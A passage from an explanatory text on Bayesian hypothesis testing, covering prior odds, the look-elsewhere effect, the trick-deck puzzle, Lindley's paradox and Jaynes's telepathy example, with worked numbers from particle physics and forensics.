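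Earlier evidence is another source, since the posterior odds from one investigation can be the prior odds for the next, as long as nobody counts the same data twice. When all these sources run out, we have to use judgement. D'Agostini has a good check on whether people mean the probabilities they state. When physicists report an upper limit at 90% confidence, he asks whether they really believe there is a 10% chance that the true value is above it. He may also ask them for a 50% limit and offer an even bet on it, choosing the side himself. The same check works for prior odds. Someone who gives odds of a thousand to one against a hypothesis but would refuse to bet against it at a hundred to one doesn't hold those odds.

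Prior odds based on judgement are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more. This hardly matters when the Bayes factor is 10¹⁰ and the prior odds are around 1 to 1,000. In our running example, where the Bayes factor is 4.1, a tenfold difference in the prior odds easily changes which hypothesis we favour.

### An alternative drawn around the data

Prior odds also explain what is wrong with drawing a narrow curve around a reading after seeing it. Let H0 be the standard normal and the reading be x = 0.5, a very ordinary value with a two-sided p-value of 0.62. Someone now proposes, as H1, a normal curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Its height at 0.5 is 399, compared with 0.352 for H0, so

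B10 = 399 / 0.352 ≈ 1,133.

On Jeffreys's scale this is decisive evidence against H0. If the reading had been −1.2, the same person could have drawn the curve around −1.2 and got a factor of about 2,050. For a reading of x, the factor is 1,000 × e^(x²/2), which is never below 1,000. So whatever the reading, someone can find a hypothesis that is favored over H0 by a factor of at least 1,000, even if H0 is true.

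Before the reading, however, there was no reason to pick 0.5. Suppose we thought that the readings might come from some curve of this width but had no idea where its centre was, and considered every centre from −3 to 3 equally probable. A curve that is 399 high has the same area as a rectangle of that height with a width of 1/399, or about 0.0025. About 2,400 such rectangles fit side by side between −3 and 3, so the family amounts to about 2,400 separate hypotheses. The one at 0.5 gets 1/2,400 of the family's prior probability, and the rest give the reading practically no probability. The Bayes factor for the whole family is

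1,133 / 2,400 ≈ 0.47,

which slightly favours H0. We can check this without counting rectangles. Averaged over all the centres, the family has a density of 1/6, or 0.167, at any reading well inside the range, and 0.167 / 0.352 is again 0.47.

The penalty for choosing the centre late can go in either the prior odds or the Bayes factor. If the family has even prior odds against H0, the curve at 0.5 has prior odds of 1 to 2,400, and multiplying these by its Bayes factor of 1,133 gives posterior odds of 0.47. Multiplying the family's even prior odds by its Bayes factor of 0.47 gives the same answer. Fowlie (2016), in *Bayes-factor of the ATLAS diphoton excess*, explains the same trade-off for physical theories with an unknown parameter. Narrowing a theory to a small range of the parameter can raise the Bayes factor, but the narrower theory's prior probability falls to match.

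The reading gives us slightly less reason than before to believe that any of the family's narrow curves is right. If one of them is, though, its centre is almost certainly within about 0.003 of 0.5.

A second reading can change this. A reading of 0.5005 fits the curve suggested by the first reading very well. After allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the centre, its Bayes factor is about 750, so the family leads by about 360 to 1 over the two readings. A reading of 0.52 has a factor of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, which effectively rules out the family. The first reading does count as evidence, but with a factor of 0.47, not 1,133. Scientists' common rule that the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also be used to test it is therefore good practical advice, but slightly too strict.

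### Searching in many places

Physicists call the same problem the *look-elsewhere effect*. When they search for a new particle, they often don't know its mass, so they scan a range of masses for an excess of events over the expected background. If there is no particle, the *local p-value* is the probability of an excess at least as large as the observed one at the same mass, and the *global p-value* is the probability of one at least as significant anywhere in the range. The *trial factor* is the global p-value divided by the local one.

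Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, give the example of the Higgs boson, the last particle of the Standard Model (the established theory of particle physics) to be found. In 2012 ATLAS, one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, reported a local p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.9 sigma. Over the whole search range, from 110 to 600 GeV, the global p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1 sigma. The trial factor was therefore about 100. (Physicists measure particle masses in GeV, and a proton is a little under 1 GeV.)

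Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, connect the trial factor to Bayes factors. They relate it to the prior volume divided by the posterior volume, which is the range of parameter values we considered possible before the data divided by the range that remains plausible afterwards. In our example, this ratio is 6 / 0.0025 = 2,400, the same number as before. So a Bayesian who spreads the prior over many places and a frequentist who corrects the p-value for searching them make much the same adjustment.

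They also share the problem of deciding how many places to count. If we had allowed centres from −30 to 30, the Bayes factor for the family would have been 0.047. In an example from Grosso and colleagues, a graduate student might count only the masses in one analysis, while the spokesperson for the whole experiment could count every analysis its members are running, so an excess that impresses the student may be unremarkable to the spokesperson. By convention, physicists use the range of the published analysis, and Grosso and colleagues ask them to state it.

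In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the whole field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps in its graphs every year. A 4 sigma fluctuation happens by chance about once in 32,000 tries, so he expected several every year and told theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma. Around that time G. Lynch wrote a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones with no real bumps. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

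Rosenfeld's count also gives rough prior odds. Suppose that only one in 100,000 potential bumps is a real particle. For a shifted normal curve, a result u standard errors from H0 has a likelihood ratio of at most e^(u²/2), which is about 3,000 at 4 sigma and 270,000 at 5 sigma. So the posterior odds that a bump is real are at best 1 to 33 at 4 sigma and about 2.7 to 1 at 5 sigma. Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat a bump below about 5 sigma only as a reason to repeat the experiment, which seems about right.

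### The trick deck

A deck of cards shows the problem with choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data. We turn over the top card of a shuffled deck and find the ace of diamonds. That card has probability 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, so the data favour the trick deck by 52 to 1. Whatever card we turn over, the likelihood ratio is 52 in favour of a deck made up entirely of that card. We could therefore claim strong evidence against a normal deck every time, even if every deck were normal.

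Royall, a likelihoodist, accepts the ratio in this example and thinks that people who find it disturbing are confusing evidence with belief. The ace is strong evidence for the trick deck over the normal one, but we remain unconvinced because it isn't strong enough to overcome our prior beliefs.

Mayo (2014), in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, objects that Royall brings in beliefs only to explain away disagreements with the law of likelihood, and that his account cannot distinguish a hypothesis stated in advance from one made up to fit the card. The second objection is fair against anyone who reports only the likelihood ratio of 52. A normal deck will produce a misleading ratio of 52 one time in 52 if somebody names the ace of diamonds beforehand, but every time if they name the card after seeing it.

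Some likelihoodists would restrict the law. *The likelihood principle does not entail a `sure thing'* (2015) argues that the law applies only to different parameter values within the same statistical model. This restriction may not exclude the trick deck, because we can easily build a model with 53 possible decks, one normal and 52 that each consist of one card repeated.

A Bayesian can use that model to resolve the puzzle. Suppose that one deck in 1,000 is a trick deck, and that each of the 52 kinds is equally common. The prior odds on the deck of aces of diamonds are then about 1 to 52,000. Turning over the ace multiplies them by 52, which gives about 1 to 1,000. The odds that the deck was a trick deck of any kind were also about 1 to 1,000 before we turned over the card, so they haven't changed. The card only ruled out the other 51 kinds of trick deck. If we put it back, shuffle, and turn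 over the ace of diamonds again, the odds rise to about 1 to 19, because the first draw had already ruled out those other kinds.

*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* compares two versions of the puzzle in which we draw a ten of diamonds. In one, somebody tells us before the draw that the deck is either normal or all tens of diamonds. In the other, we draw the card without any warning. The likelihood ratio for the trick deck over a normal one is 52 in both. According to the paper, this feels disturbing but isn't a problem, since we could have listed all the possible decks in advance. Our reaction also includes our prior expectations, which are very different in the two versions because the warning raises the prior odds on one trick deck and leaves out the other 51.

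### Conceivable and believable alternatives

For any surprising result, we can imagine a hypothesis that would have made it likely. D'Agostini thinks such an alternative matters only if we can also believe it. He credits this distinction between conceivable and believable hypotheses to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that nothing is freer than the human imagination. If nobody has any reason to believe an alternative, or somebody invented it just to explain the result, its prior odds are close to zero.

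A famous example came from the LHC in December 2015, when its two large general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, both found more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of around 750 GeV. The local significance was 3.9 sigma in ATLAS and 3.4 sigma in CMS, and the global significance was 2.1 sigma and 1.6 sigma. Theorists wrote many papers about what new particle might explain the excess. Fowlie used the ATLAS data to calculate the Bayes factor for the Standard Model plus a new particle against the Standard Model alone, allowing the particle any mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV and a wide range of other properties.

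| ATLAS data | Bayes factor for a new particle |
|---|---|
| Earlier run, at lower energy | 0.71 |
| 2015 run | 4.6 |
| Both of these combined | 7.7 |
| Combined, with the 2016 data added | 0.73 |

Fowlie also found a combined local significance of 4.1 sigma when excitement was highest, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4,500 for the particle that best fitted the data. That particle is the equivalent of the curve drawn around 0.5. Spreading the prior over all the possible masses and other properties reduced the ratio to 7.7.

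The 7.7 depends on the choice of prior within the family. Fowlie gave equal weight to equal ratios of mass and width (how spread out the particle's mass is). When he gave equal weight to equal differences, which favours heavy and broad particles, the factor rose to 39.7. He considered that choice somewhat dishonest, because theory suggested a narrow particle if anything. D'Agostini describes the factor as around 10 and says the exact value doesn't matter, because a factor of that size is a weak indication that should not change a sceptic's mind very much. In August 2016 the experimenters announced that the excess had not reappeared in a much larger data set and seemed to be a statistical fluctuation.

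D'Agostini contrasts this with the Higgs boson. The Standard Model needed it, and other measurements had already given a rough idea of its mass. Many physicists who had followed the subject for years were therefore highly confident after the 2011 data, before the signal reached 5 sigma. D'Agostini thinks that CDF, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, could also have claimed to have observed the Higgs if it had done a Bayesian analysis. Suppose a physicist gave the Higgs prior odds of 10 to 1 and an unexpected particle near 750 GeV prior odds of 1 to 1,000. The same Bayes factor of 7.7 would raise the odds to 77 to 1 for the Higgs but only to about 1 to 130 for the other particle.

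The physicist Alvaro de Rujula jokes that if you disbelieve every 3 sigma result, supposedly 99.7% certain, you will be right 99.7% of the time. We should expect roughly this if most of the claims are improbable beforehand. When the alternative hypothesis is a shifted normal curve, a 3 sigma result has a likelihood ratio of at most 90, so prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 11 at best.

Calling an alternative "not believable" can become an excuse for ignoring surprises. D'Agostini writes that the prior odds on an unbelievable alternative tend to zero. They shouldn't reach zero, because no Bayes factor can raise odds of exactly zero. Scientists have also been wrong about what is believable. The best protection is to state low prior odds as a number, such as 1 to 10⁶, so that everyone can see how much evidence would overturn them.

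### Reporting the factor or the posterior

When people disagree about the prior odds, we could report only the Bayes factor and let readers supply their own prior odds. D'Agostini recommends this when the prior odds dominate the conclusion and nobody agrees on them. He calls the factor an unbiased way to report how strongly the data support each hypothesis. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder define evidence as something that should change how credible a claim is to a reasonable person, and use the Bayes factor to measure it. Bayes factors from independent data can also be multiplied together, whereas multiplying posterior odds from five laboratories that started from the same prior odds would count those prior odds five times.

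Forensic scientists often report only the Bayes factor and leave the prior odds to the court. For example, an expert might testify that the match is a million times more probable if the suspect left the trace than if an unrelated person did. The court then combines this with the alibi, the witnesses and other evidence, which the expert hasn't heard and has no special skill in judging. An expert who announced a probability of guilt would have to guess at that evidence, and jurors who then added it themselves would count it twice.

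In practice, though, jurors may not know how to do their part. Some will take "a million times more probable" as odds of a million to one on guilt. Sceptics have long argued that formulas will only confuse juries, and in *R v Adams*, an English DNA case, the Court of Appeal objected to asking jurors to work through Bayes' theorem. The expert also has to choose the alternative hypothesis, and the factor would be far smaller than a million if the alternative suspect were the defendant's brother.

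D'Agostini admits that this is a problem for experimenters too. They cannot report a single Bayes factor, because it depends on the alternative hypothesis, and different theorists have different alternatives. He suggests that they report Bayes factors for the popular alternatives, or publish the probability of the data under H0 so that others can calculate the rest.

The trick deck is the strongest argument against reporting the Bayes factor alone. A ratio of 52 means something very different if somebody named the card after the draw rather than before, and readers can't choose sensible prior odds without knowing which happened. It is probably best to also report how the hypotheses were chosen and the prior odds needed to reach some conclusion. For the 750 GeV excess, an experimenter could say that only readers whose prior odds for a new particle were better than 1 to 7.7 should now think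 it more probable than not.

### Costs and the threshold for acting

To decide what to do, we need the costs of the two possible mistakes as well as the posterior odds. Let C1 be the cost of acting on H1 when H0 is true, and C0 the cost of acting on H0 when H1 is true. The Bayesian rule for minimising expected loss, which we met with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is then to act on H1 when

posterior odds > C1 / C0, or equivalently B10 > (C1 / C0) / prior odds.

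The next table applies this to some of the earlier examples. The costs are invented, except for the ratio of 1,000 for a conviction, which is the standard Kass and Raftery mention for criminal trials.

| Decision | Prior odds | C1 / C0 | B10 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a random Italian a second HIV test | 1 to 600 | 1/100 | 6 |
| Start treating a random Italian for HIV | 1 to 600 | 20 | 12,000 |
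| Convict one of five million possible culprits | 1 to 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 5 billion |
| Announce a particle that theory predicts | 10 to 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Announce an unexpected particle | 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

A single positive HIV test, with a Bayes factor of 500, easily justifies a second test but not treatment. If a second positive result is independent of the first, the combined factor is 250,000, which is enough for treatment. The combined factor would be much smaller if something in this person's blood caused a false positive every time.

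Particle physicists use 5 sigma for discoveries but only 95% confidence for ruling out a particle at a given mass. Grosso and colleagues attribute this difference to the consequences of each error. A false discovery can lead a whole field to reorganise its work around a fluctuation, whereas a particle that was wrongly ruled out will probably be found later. They also say that a threshold lower than 5 sigma may be appropriate for observing pairs of Higgs bosons, which the Standard Model predicts, than for an arbitrary new particle, and that this distinction is ultimately Bayesian. Physicists who insist on 5 sigma for everything are in effect treating every hypothesis as equally plausible and every mistake as equally harmful. Grosso and colleagues would still keep the 5 sigma rule for new particles, but apply it to the global significance, so that the trial factor is calculated explicitly instead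 of being covered by an unstated safety margin in the threshold.

### Very strong evidence in daily life

Mark Xu argues in a short essay, *Strong Evidence is Common*, that we meet Bayes factors in the millions all the time. When he tells someone that his name is Mark Xu, they would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says so. Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger had this name were at most about 1 to 1,000,000. His statement must therefore have had a Bayes factor of about 20 million, or 73 decibans. Reading on Wikipedia that a city is the capital of a country, or hearing someone say that they can juggle, is also very strong evidence.

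We thought of the name "Mark Xu" only after he said it, just as we thought of the particular trick deck only after seeing the ace. We believe him but not the trick-deck hypothesis because the prior odds on the family differ: most people are honest about their names, whereas very few decks are trick decks. Suppose that 20 out of 21 people give their real names and the rest pick a name at random from a million equally common ones. "Mark Xu" is then equally probable from an honest person and from a liar, so hearing it leaves the odds on honesty at 20 to 1. If he is honest, his name must be Mark Xu. The millionfold part of the factor only picks out one name from a million, just as the ace picks out one trick deck from 52.

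One reader of Xu's essay reasonably objected that they would be suspicious of a stranger who claimed to be named Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Plenty of ordinary names are just as rare, but people who are joking are much more likely to choose a famous one. The same reader quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between unlikely and fishy results. Every order of a shuffled deck is equally unlikely, at about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but a deck in perfect order is also fishy because we can easily believe that nobody shuffled it.

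Xu also suggests that we could become 50% sure of being among the top 1% of stock traders with evidence of only 200 to 1, though 99 to 1 would be enough. Another reader replied that such evidence is hard to get, because a trader's good results in one period barely predict results in the next. Xu's everyday examples mostly involve a reliable source telling us something, and strong evidence may be harder to find when nobody knows the answer.

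Evidence can also make an improbable hypothesis likely much more easily than it can make a likely one almost certain. Marcello Herreshoff gives the example of identity thieves with perfect forgeries of their victims' driving licences. If one person in 1,000 is such a thief, no licence can make us more than 99.9% sure that we are talking to the real Mark Xu. We are equally likely to see the same licence whether the person is Mark Xu or a thief, so looking at it a second time has a Bayes factor of 1.

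## Hypotheses with free parameters, and a missing third hypothesis

Most hypotheses that scientists want to test are composite, like "the drug works" or "the coin is biased", which means they allow more than one value of a parameter. We can still calculate a Bayes factor for them once we have weighted the possible values.

### Averaging over the parameters

Write θ for the parameter and g(θ) for the weight that H1 gives to each value of it, with the weights adding up to 1. The *marginal likelihood* of H1 is its likelihood averaged over θ:

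P(D | H1) = ∫ P(D | θ) g(θ) dθ.

If θ has only a few possible values, the integral is a weighted sum. Suppose a biased coin lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time, so that five heads in a row have probability 0.078 or 0.59. If we weight the two equally, the average is 0.33, and the Bayes factor against a fair coin is about 10.7. If we think the 60% coin is nine times as common as the 90% coin, the average falls to 0.13 and the Bayes factor to 4.1.

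These weights are a second kind of prior. The prior odds describe how probable it is that the coin is biased, while the weights describe how biased it would be if it were. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, use separate symbols for the two. They note that people sometimes read the Bayes factor as the odds implied by the data alone, because it doesn't include the prior odds, but that this is wrong because it depends on the weights. Changing the prior odds takes a single multiplication, whereas changing the weights requires recalculating the Bayes factor.

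The averaging penalises a hypothesis for spreading its predictions widely. Suppose that H1 gives equal weight to every possible bias from 0 to 1. Every number of heads in n tosses, from 0 to n, then has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). For five tosses that is 1/6, and the results against a fair coin are:

| Heads in five tosses | Fair coin | Any bias, equally weighted | B10 | B10 for the best-fitting bias |
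|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.167 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.167 | 1.07 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 5.3 | 32 |

The best-fitting bias never gives the observed result a lower probability than the fair coin does, because we choose it after seeing the result. The average over possible biases can give a lower probability, and does for three heads. This penalty arises because the probabilities of all the results must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that spreads its probability over many results can't give much to any one of them. The same penalty applied to the family of narrow curves with unknown centres.

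### Lindley's paradox

For large samples, the penalty can turn a "significant" result into evidence for H0. Suppose we take n readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. Under H0 the true mean is 0. Under H1 it could be anything, and we weight the possible means by a standard normal curve. The average of the readings then follows a normal curve centred on 0 under both hypotheses, with a width of 1/√n under H0 and √(1 + 1/n) under H1. If the observed average lies z standard errors from 0,

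B10 = [1/√(n + 1)] × exp[(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)].

The first term is the ratio of the two widths, which is the penalty. The second rewards H1 for fitting better in the tails of H0, but for z = 1.96 it never exceeds 6.8. So if we fix z at 1.96, which fixes the two-sided p-value at 0.05, and let the sample grow, the penalty eventually wins:

| Readings | Observed average | B10 | Probability of H0 from even prior odds |
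|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.8 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.22 | 82% |
| 16,818 | 0.015 | 1/19 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1/147 | 99.3% |

With 16,818 readings, H0 has a probability of 95%, yet the standard test rejects it at the 5% level. Harold Jeffreys described this conflict in 1939, but it is called Lindley's paradox after Dennis Lindley, who published it as a "statistical paradox" in 1957.

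The third column falls because the observed average must shrink to keep z at 1.96. An average of 0.015 is slightly far from 0 under H0, but H1 predicts averages anywhere between about −2 and 2, so a value this close to 0 is much less likely under H1. This reverses the two-widths example, where H1 was 1,000 times narrower than H0 and readings near the centre favoured H1. Here H1 is 130 times wider, and a reading in the tail of H0 favours H0. In both examples, the Bayes factor and the p-value conflict because only the Bayes factor depends on how spread out H1's predictions are.

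*Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Spanos, 2019) uses a more realistic example from the statistician Mervyn Stone. A theory predicts that exactly one fifth of some particle collisions are of type A, and physicists record 106,298 of type A out of 527,135. This is 871 more than the theory predicts, or 3.0 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.0027. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely under H1, however, the result has a probability of 0.0000154 under the theory and 1/527,136, or 0.0000019, under H1, so the Bayes factor favours the theory by about 8 to 1.

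A large enough sample will not always favour H0, though the table may suggest it will. If the true mean is 0.1, z grows with the square root of the sample size instead of staying at 1.96. It is about 10 for 10,000 readings, which gives a Bayes factor of around 10¹⁹ against H0. We would see a z of 1.96 in an enormous sample if H0 were true and we were a bit unlucky, or if the true mean were tiny.

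### Ever wider weights

We can also keep the data fixed and widen the weights. The statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out the consequences in a comment on Lindley's paper. Take the 100 readings with an average of 0.196, so that z is 1.96, and change only the standard deviation of the weights that H1 gives to the possible means:

| Standard deviation of the weights | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 2.1 for H1 |
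| 1 | 1.5 for H0 |
| 10 | 15 for H0 |
| 100 | 147 for H0 |
| 1,000 | 1,465 for H0 |

The Bayes factor in favour of H0 grows without limit as the prior on the mean under H1 widens, so anyone can support H0 by being vague enough about H1. Someone who tries to be neutral by treating every mean, however large, as equally probable under H1 gets an infinite Bayes factor for H0 whatever the data.

This problem does not arise when we only want to estimate the mean. If H1 is true, our best estimate is 0.194 when the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and 0.196 when it is 1,000. This is why people who are used to vague priors in estimation can go badly wrong when they use the same priors in a test.

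The first row gives the strongest support for H1 that normal weights centred on 0 allow. Berger and Sellke calculated the limits for much broader classes of weights. With even prior odds, H0 still has a probability of at least 29% after a result with z = 1.96 if the weights are symmetrical about H0 and never increase away from it, at least 23% if they are only symmetrical, and at least 13% whatever the weights. Vagueness in H1 therefore explains why the Bayes factor can favour H0 strongly, but not why a p-value of 0.05 is such weak evidence against H0, because the evidence is weak even with the weights that most favour H1.

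They also restate this for readers who distrust priors, using the example of an astronomer who looks through old records of tests in which the truth later came out. The astronomer finds that about half of the null hypotheses were true. Among the tests where z fell between 1.96 and 2, at least 22% of the null hypotheses were true, which the astronomer could not have learned from the p-value of 0.05.

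### Objections to the average

Spanos defends the frequentist side using an idea of Mayo's. A good test becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, so he sees nothing paradoxical in a test detecting a tiny departure from H0 in a huge sample. He thinks the mistake is to treat "reject H0" as the same evidence whatever the sample size. Mayo's remedy is to ask which departures from H0 the data warrant, given how well the test can detect them. For the collisions, this reasoning supports a rate above about 0.2007 but not above 0.203.

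Spanos also argues that the Bayes factor of 8 is misleading. The best-fitting rate, 0.20165, makes the data 89 times as probable as the theory does, and every rate between 0.2 and about 0.2033 fits better than 0.2. H1 contains all these rates, but its equal weighting of all possible rates puts 99.6% of the weight on rates too far from 0.2 to have more than a negligible likelihood.

This criticism applies more to the equal weighting than to the averaging itself. Equal weighting is a strange choice for a physicist who knows that the rate is near a fifth. If the theory that the rate is one fifth is a serious candidate, and no rival theory predicts 0.20165, we should not give 0.20165 full credit for fitting the data. But if nobody believes that the rate is exactly 0.2, the comparison is pointless. Berger and Sellke defend point null hypotheses as approximations to small intervals. For the collisions,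 the interval would have to be much narrower than the standard error of 0.00055, and few theories outside physics are that precise.

Simonsohn (2019), in *Hyp-Chart, the Missing Link Between P-values and Bayes Factors*, objects to the average on behalf of social scientists. Suppose two groups of 500 people differ by 0.15 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.02. The default Bayes factor is 1, which suggests that the data are uninformative. Yet the data are 11 times as probable if the true difference is 0.2 as if it is zero. The default weights include large effects and effects in the wrong direction, which the data contradict, and this lowers the average. Simonsohn would prefer a chart of the likelihood ratio against H0 for every possible effect, so that readers can look up the effects they care about.

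The same observed difference of 0.15 also changes sides as the sample grows:

| People per group | Default Bayes factor | Likelihood ratio, 0.2 against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | more than 3 for H0 | 2.1 for 0.2 |
| 500 | 1 | 11 for 0.2 |
| 750 | 3.7 for H1 | 42 for 0.2 |

Simonsohn thinks most social scientists would find this unacceptable. The reversal seems less troubling than he suggests, since a difference of 0.15 is 1.3 standard errors from zero in the smallest study and 2.9 in the largest. His complaint about the default weights is more serious, but a researcher can answer it by choosing weights that express the theory. Someone who expects a difference between 0 and 0.4, with all values equally likely, would get a Bayes factor of about 6.5, rather than 1, from the groups of 500. The chart is a good way to show readers where such a number comes from. It can't replace the average, because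 readers can't use it to judge whether there is an effect until someone decides how much weight each effect size deserves.

### Estimating the Bayes factor from a p-value

Since the penalty depends mostly on the sample size, it is possible to get a rough Bayes factor from a published p-value. Aust and colleagues revive an approximation that Jeffreys devised in the 1930s. When the data are precise compared with the weights, only values of θ close to the estimate contribute to the average, so the marginal likelihood of H1 is roughly the height of g(θ) at the estimate. If the weights are about as wide as the scatter of a single observation, this leads to a simple rule for two-sided p-values up to 0.10:

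B01 ≈ 3p√n,

where B01 is 1/B10, the Bayes factor in favour of H0. With p = 0.05 and n = 100 the rule gives 1.5 in favour of H0, the same as the table for Lindley's paradox, and with n = 16,818 it gives 19.5 instead of 19. A p-value of 0.005 with n = 100 gives about 6.7 in favour of H1. For comparisons of two groups, n is not the total number of people but an effective sample size, which is half the size of each group when they are equal.

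The number 3 is rounded. Calculated from the normal curve, it should be about 2.6 at p = 0.10, 3.6 at p = 0.01 and 4.5 at p = 0.001. These differences are all within the factor of 3 that Jeffreys tolerated as error. For larger p-values the approximation has a ceiling of √n, so with these weights a study with 100 observations can never favour H0 by more than about 10 to 1, however close to zero the estimate is. This limit is useful for checking claims that a study has shown there is no effect.

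Aust and colleagues tested Jeffreys's approximation, from which the rule comes, on the 704 published t-tests and 39 comparisons of proportions. Its error exceeded a factor of 3 only for t-tests with very small samples. It also followed the Bayes factors closely for the 39 comparisons, although the p-values alone had shown no clear relationship to them. Aust and colleagues used the same weights for the approximation and the full calculation, so the test shows that the approximation is accurate but not whether the default weights suit any particular study.

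The approximation makes five assumptions:

- The parameter being tested doesn't depend on other parameters about which we have strong prior opinions.
- The estimate follows a normal curve around the true value.
- The weights form a smooth curve with a total of 1, and the curve is above zero at the estimate.
- The standard error is much smaller than the width of the weights, or the weights curve only slightly near the estimate.
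- Nobody has adjusted the p-value for multiple comparisons.

The fourth assumption excludes narrow weights, and the approximation also can't handle an H1 whose predictions are narrower than those of H0. In this setting, H1 averages copies of H0's normal curve with different centres, which can only make the curve wider. Under a formula of this kind, a reading of exactly 0 could therefore never be evidence against H0, whereas in the two-widths example it is.

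The simple rule is also flawed in small samples because it uses the data twice by centring the weights on the estimate. For p = 0.005 and n = 10, it gives a Bayes factor of 16 in favour of H1, compared with 11 if the weights are centred on H0.

### When both hypotheses are wrong

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses but doesn't show whether either fits the data well. In our running example, where H0 is the standard normal and H1 has a mean of 2, a reading of 10 favours H1 by 66 million to 1. The reading is also eight standard deviations from the mean of H1, so nobody should believe H1 on this evidence. The same reading would favour a normal distribution with mean 10 and the same standard deviation over H1 by about 10¹⁴ to 1. A tiny p-value under both hypotheses is a good reason to look for a third.

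Smithson (2019), in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, warns that the same thing can happen less visibly when researchers use a Bayes factor to support H0. Suppose an event occurs 524 times in 985 trials. H0 is that its rate is 0.5, and H1 gives equal weight to every rate. The probability of the data is 0.0034 under H0 and 0.0010 under H1, so the data favour H0 by 3.3 to 1, which is "substantial" evidence on Jeffreys's scale. But the data also favour every rate from about 0.510 to 0.553 over H0 by more than 3 to 1. A researcher who reports only the first comparison would conclude that the rate is probably 0.5, though comparing 0.5 with 0.53 would lead to the opposite conclusion.

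Such conflicts are fairly common in large samples. With 5,000 normal readings and a threshold of 3 for both comparisons, Smithson calculates that they occur 12.6% of the time even when H0 is true, rising towards 13.8% as the sample grows. With a threshold of 10, the limit is 3.2%. He concludes that Bayes factors can't prove a point null hypothesis, and suggests deciding in advance on a small range around it to treat as practically the same.

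How often some specific alternative beats a true H0 also counts against part of Smithson's argument. It happens this often only because, as with the trick deck, we pick the alternative after seeing the data. But Smithson is right that "the data favour H0 over H1" is a much weaker claim than "the data favour H0". The difference matters most when the comparison leaves out a better explanation.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

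The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an extreme example in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* of his textbook chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012). Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy in an experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. She had a one in five chance of guessing each card correctly by luck, so we would expect 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 (25.4%), which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

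Let H0 be that she is guessing by chance and H1 that she is telepathic enough to guess correctly 25.36% of the time. The probability of exactly 9,410 correct guesses is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹ under H0 and about 0.005 under H1, so the Bayes factor is around 10¹³⁶, or 1,360 decibans. Jaynes warns against using the normal curve for the tails, since here it would exaggerate the factor by more than eight orders of magnitude. He had put his prior probability for this kind of extrasensory perception at −100 decibans, or about one in 10¹⁰. Even so, the posterior odds would be about 10¹²⁶ to 1 in favour of telepathy.

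Jaynes still doesn't believe in telepathy, because the calculation left out other hypotheses. The experimenters may have made mistakes in their records. Mrs Stewart may have tricked them with a small mirror, or somebody may have omitted her bad days or invented the whole experiment. He groups all of these under "deception", whether intentional or not. The reported score is about as probable under deception as under telepathy, so the data hardly change the odds between the two.

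Suppose that we give deception a prior probability of one in 1,000, and telepathy one in 10¹⁰:

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the data | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.999 | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | about 10⁻¹³³ |
| Deception | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.9999999 |
| Telepathy | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005 | 10⁻⁷ |

The data raise the probability of telepathy only a thousandfold. That is the most that ruling out chance can do, so an even more impressive score would not raise it further. Almost all the probability that chance loses goes to deception. Jaynes concludes that reports of sensational results are self-defeating, because the more improbable the results are by chance, the more strongly they point to deception.

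A cheat could have produced almost any score, and this flexibility should lower the marginal likelihood of deception. If every success rate from 20% to 100% were equally likely under deception, the probability of 9,410 correct guesses would fall from 0.005 to about 0.00003, a factor of about 140. The odds would still favor deception over telepathy by some 70,000 to 1. The marginal likelihood of telepathy should also fall by a similar factor, because nobody had predicted a rate of 25.36% before the experiment.

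Low prior odds on a marvel can be mistaken, as in Jaynes's example of meteorites. When the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. Physicists who announce a very improbable signal likewise have to rule out a detector fault, which is the equivalent of deception.

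The way to persuade a sceptic is therefore to make deception less probable, not to collect more data of the same kind. Jaynes learned this when he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a Bayesian method for measuring the frequencies in a signal. Its resolution was orders of magnitude better than the usual method's, and at first other researchers did not believe them. Jaynes thinks they would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once. The two won people over by giving away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on data of their choosing.

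## Data that fit too well: Mendel's peas

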